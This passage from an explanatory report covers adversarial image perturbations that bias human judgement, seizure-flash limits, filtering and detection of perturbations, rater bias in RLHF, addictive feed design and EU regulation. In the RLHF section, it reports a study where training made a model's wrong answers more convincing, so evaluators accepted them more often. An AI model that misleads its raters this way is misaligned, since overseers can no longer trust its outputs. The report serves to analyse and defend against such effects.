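
Changes to or from a saturated red count as potentially harmful at any brightness. Red flashes entered the guidelines because of the *Pokémon* episode, in which the fields differed in brightness by only about 25 cd/m².

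Software can check all this automatically. Jordan and Vanderheiden report that a person working frame by frame might need 30 to 60 minutes to check one minute of video, whereas broadcasters have had a commercial analyser since 2001. They cite a model estimating that, of the people who would respond to the strongest possible flicker on a 60-inch television, only 0.1 percent would remain at risk if programmes met the British limits of 2001. According to *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*, seizures attributed to television fell in Japan after the rules came in, though this association does not show that the rules caused the fall.

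The limits protect people who could not react in time to protect themselves. A viewer takes at least 160 milliseconds to react, and a video at 60 frames a second shows nine frames in that time. Attackers have deliberately posted flashing animations to epilepsy forums and hashtags since 2008. In 2023, Britain made it an offence to send such images with intent to harm.

Optimised stimuli share few of the features that made this standard possible. A subtle perturbation differs from picture to picture, so there is no flash rate or stripe count to look for. No one has shown that it causes injury. The ITU expects harmful flashes and patterns to be "obviously discernible". At the screen brightness its guidance assumes for ordinary television, a perturbation at epsilon 2 changes brightness by at most about 4 cd/m², a fifth of the limit, so an analyser would pass it.

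Protecting people from a feed is difficult because any harm depends on how much they watch and what they give up to do so, rather than on a single frame or video. Even the limits meant to prevent seizures don't deal well with accumulated exposure. The ITU says the cumulative risk of long runs of flashes is unknown, and warns that more than five seconds of flashing might be dangerous even within the limits.

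### Filtering and detecting perturbations

No one seems to have tested whether compressing, shrinking or blurring a perturbed picture removes its effect on people. Engineers usually judge such filters by whether a neural network classifies the picture correctly again, which is a poor guide to whether it still affects people.

Resizing will probably not help much, because Veerabadran and colleagues designed their perturbations to keep working when resized, and the perturbations still biased people who viewed them on home screens of many sizes.

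The effect of compression is harder to predict. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. At medium quality, the rounding steps for brightness run from about 10 for coarse patterns to over 100 for fine ones. A perturbation at epsilon 2 can change the strength of any one pattern by at most 16. In a block with little fine detail of its own, rounding removes the fine part of the perturbation, while much of the coarse part can survive. If people respond mainly to the coarse part, as the work on robustified networks suggests, compression could stop the perturbation from fooling the network but not from biasing people.

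Researchers would need about 9,800 judgements of filtered pairs, and as many of unfiltered ones, to have an 80 percent chance of showing that a filter removes a bias of two percentage points entirely. To show that it halves the bias, they would need about 39,000 of each. Larger perturbations have larger effects, so starting with those would require fewer judgements.

Anyone who has the original picture can easily detect a perturbation by subtracting the original from the altered version. A publisher could also digitally sign its pictures so that viewers can check whether anyone has altered them since. A signature doesn't help if the publisher added the perturbation before signing, or if an AI system generated the picture, in which case there is also no original to compare it with.

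A defender who doesn't have the original picture can use the fact that networks react to perturbations far more than people do. If a network's answer changes when someone blurs the picture slightly, the picture is suspicious. But an attacker who knows about the detector can add it to the ensemble they optimise against. Better attacks have defeated defences that looked strong at first, including the multi-resolution classifier that Fort and Lakshminarayanan built. None of these methods would do much about a face edited to smile, because the smile is part of what the picture shows.

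### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

Developers who train AI systems on human ratings can collect several ratings of each answer and average them. For *n* raters who judge independently,

average rating ≈ true quality + b ± σ/√n

where *σ* is the typical size of one rater's individual error and *b* is the bias that all the raters share. Suppose that σ is 20 points on a 100-point scale and that a confident tone adds 5 points for everyone. With 16 raters, the individual errors still shift the average by about 5 points. With 400, they shift it by only 1, but the confident tone still adds 5.

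Majority voting can make evaluators more likely to accept a wrong answer if most of them miss the error. In the flawed RLHF study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted 41 percent of certain wrong answers before the model's training and 65 percent after it. If every evaluator had exactly that chance of accepting each answer, a majority of eleven would accept 27 percent before training and 85 percent after it. Voting helps only when most evaluators would notice the error. Real answers vary in how convincing they are, so the actual difference would be smaller.

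The same arithmetic applies to a subtle perturbation. If 1,000 raters each have a 52 percent chance of picking the perturbed copy, it will win a majority about nine times in ten. A company that recorded only the winner would therefore make a faint bias much stronger in its data.

More time helps if raters can use it to learn something new. Looking longer at two copies of a vase gives them no new information about which is more cat-like, and the bias in the paired experiments appeared even without a time limit. But someone with three minutes to check an answer about a long story could use more time to find the relevant passage. Wen and colleagues did not test how much a longer session would have helped.

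Checks that do not rely on the rater's impression are more promising. Developers can run a model's program on tests the model has never seen, or give the rater the source behind a quotation. They can also plant answers they know to be wrong and count how many of them raters accept, which measures the shared bias directly. With one rating on each of 200 planted answers, they would know the acceptance rate to within about 7 percentage points. The estimate will be too low unless the planted errors resemble those a trained model makes.

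### Breaks, limits and different targets

Breaks in a feed help at first, but the pop-up in *Can't Stop* soon lost its effect on people who ignored it. Turning off personalisation may work for longer, judging by the Douyin experiment.

A platform can also change what its system is rewarded for. The recommender trained partly on questionnaires raised satisfaction without reducing watch time, so regulators cannot judge such a change by watch time alone.

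Extra controls do little if the algorithm's original target, such as watch time, overrides them. The European Commission believes this is happening on TikTok. According to *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, a report by Czech public television's ČT24, the Commission found that recommending more varied videos did not substantially reduce runs of similar ones. It also found that pressing "not interested" may not be enough, because the algorithm gives watch time priority over what the user asked for. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using watch time as a signal. TikTok disputes the findings.

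Among protections against chatbots, limiting the length and speed of messages has the clearest effect. It removed the AI systems' advantage over coached debaters, but it also cuts accurate claims along with false ones. Reducing a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour may be a smaller loss to users, since people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found the colder versions about equally helpful.

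### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling or using an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The objective or the effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
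3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or "is reasonably likely to cause", significant harm to them or to others.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which do not bind courts. Their examples of subliminal techniques include images flashed too quickly to register and pictures hidden inside other pictures. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The factors they list for judging whether harm is significant include its severity, its scale, whether it lasts and how vulnerable the people affected are.

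A perturbation at epsilon 2 could plausibly meet the first condition, since participants felt that their choices were arbitrary. Its effects probably don't meet the second, because moving a tied choice by two percentage points hardly counts as "appreciably impairing" anyone's judgement. An attacker who intended a large distortion might still meet the second condition, because having that objective is enough.

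The harm condition is harder to meet. Judging which picture of an omelette looks more like a cat harms nobody. Suppose a million people would otherwise split evenly between a good loan and a ruinous one, and a perturbation pushes them toward the ruinous one as strongly as in the experiments. About 520,000 would choose it, but 500,000 would have done so anyway. The chance that the perturbation changed the decision of any one of these borrowers is under 4 percent, so no individual could show that it caused their loss. A regulator might argue that 20,000 extra bad loans are significant harm to a group, which the Act's wording allows, but there is no evidence that the effect carries over from pictures of omelettes to loans, which this argument would need.

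### European rules on addictive design

The EU is regulating feeds through other laws. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design breaches the Act. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's concern that an endless supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". A fine could reach 6 percent of global turnover, or about $11 billion if TikTok's owner, ByteDance, took in the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

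In July, the Commission reached similar preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. It objected to TikTok's recommendation algorithm on 6 November. Preliminary findings do not decide a case, and the company can still contest them.

On 11 November, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act covering businesses that deal with consumers. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on minors, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. As Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains, Article 17(1) would let adults switch off four kinds of feature:

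- automatic or uninterrupted play without regular stopping points
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity
- rewards for using the service at set times or more often
- features that simulate personal relationships

The last of these could reach companion chatbots. Minors should not get such features at all, and businesses that the KIDS Act covers would follow that law instead.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act does not depend on proof of significant harm. Article 10(1), as quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would ban online interfaces designed "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* says that a breach of the new design rules would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not have to show that it was likely to distort the average consumer's decision. A shop that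 perturbed its product photographs might therefore be easier to pursue under this law than under the AI Act, though a court would have to accept that a two-point bias is manipulation and that a photograph is part of an interface.

Two other provisions would help with feeds. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", so the general rules on unfair practices could apply to a design that keeps people watching. Under Article 34, a court or regulator could demand evidence of how a practice affects consumers. Platforms already have much of that evidence from the randomised tests they run on their users.

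Critics in the European Parliament object that adults would have to find the setting that turns addictive features off. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, who called the opt-out a "historic mistake", and reports that the Social Democrats want these features off until a user agrees to them. The experiments on interruptions give this objection some support, because people who scroll inattentively are unlikely to open a settings menu. In early December 2026, Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* noted that the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure. As drafted, its rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.
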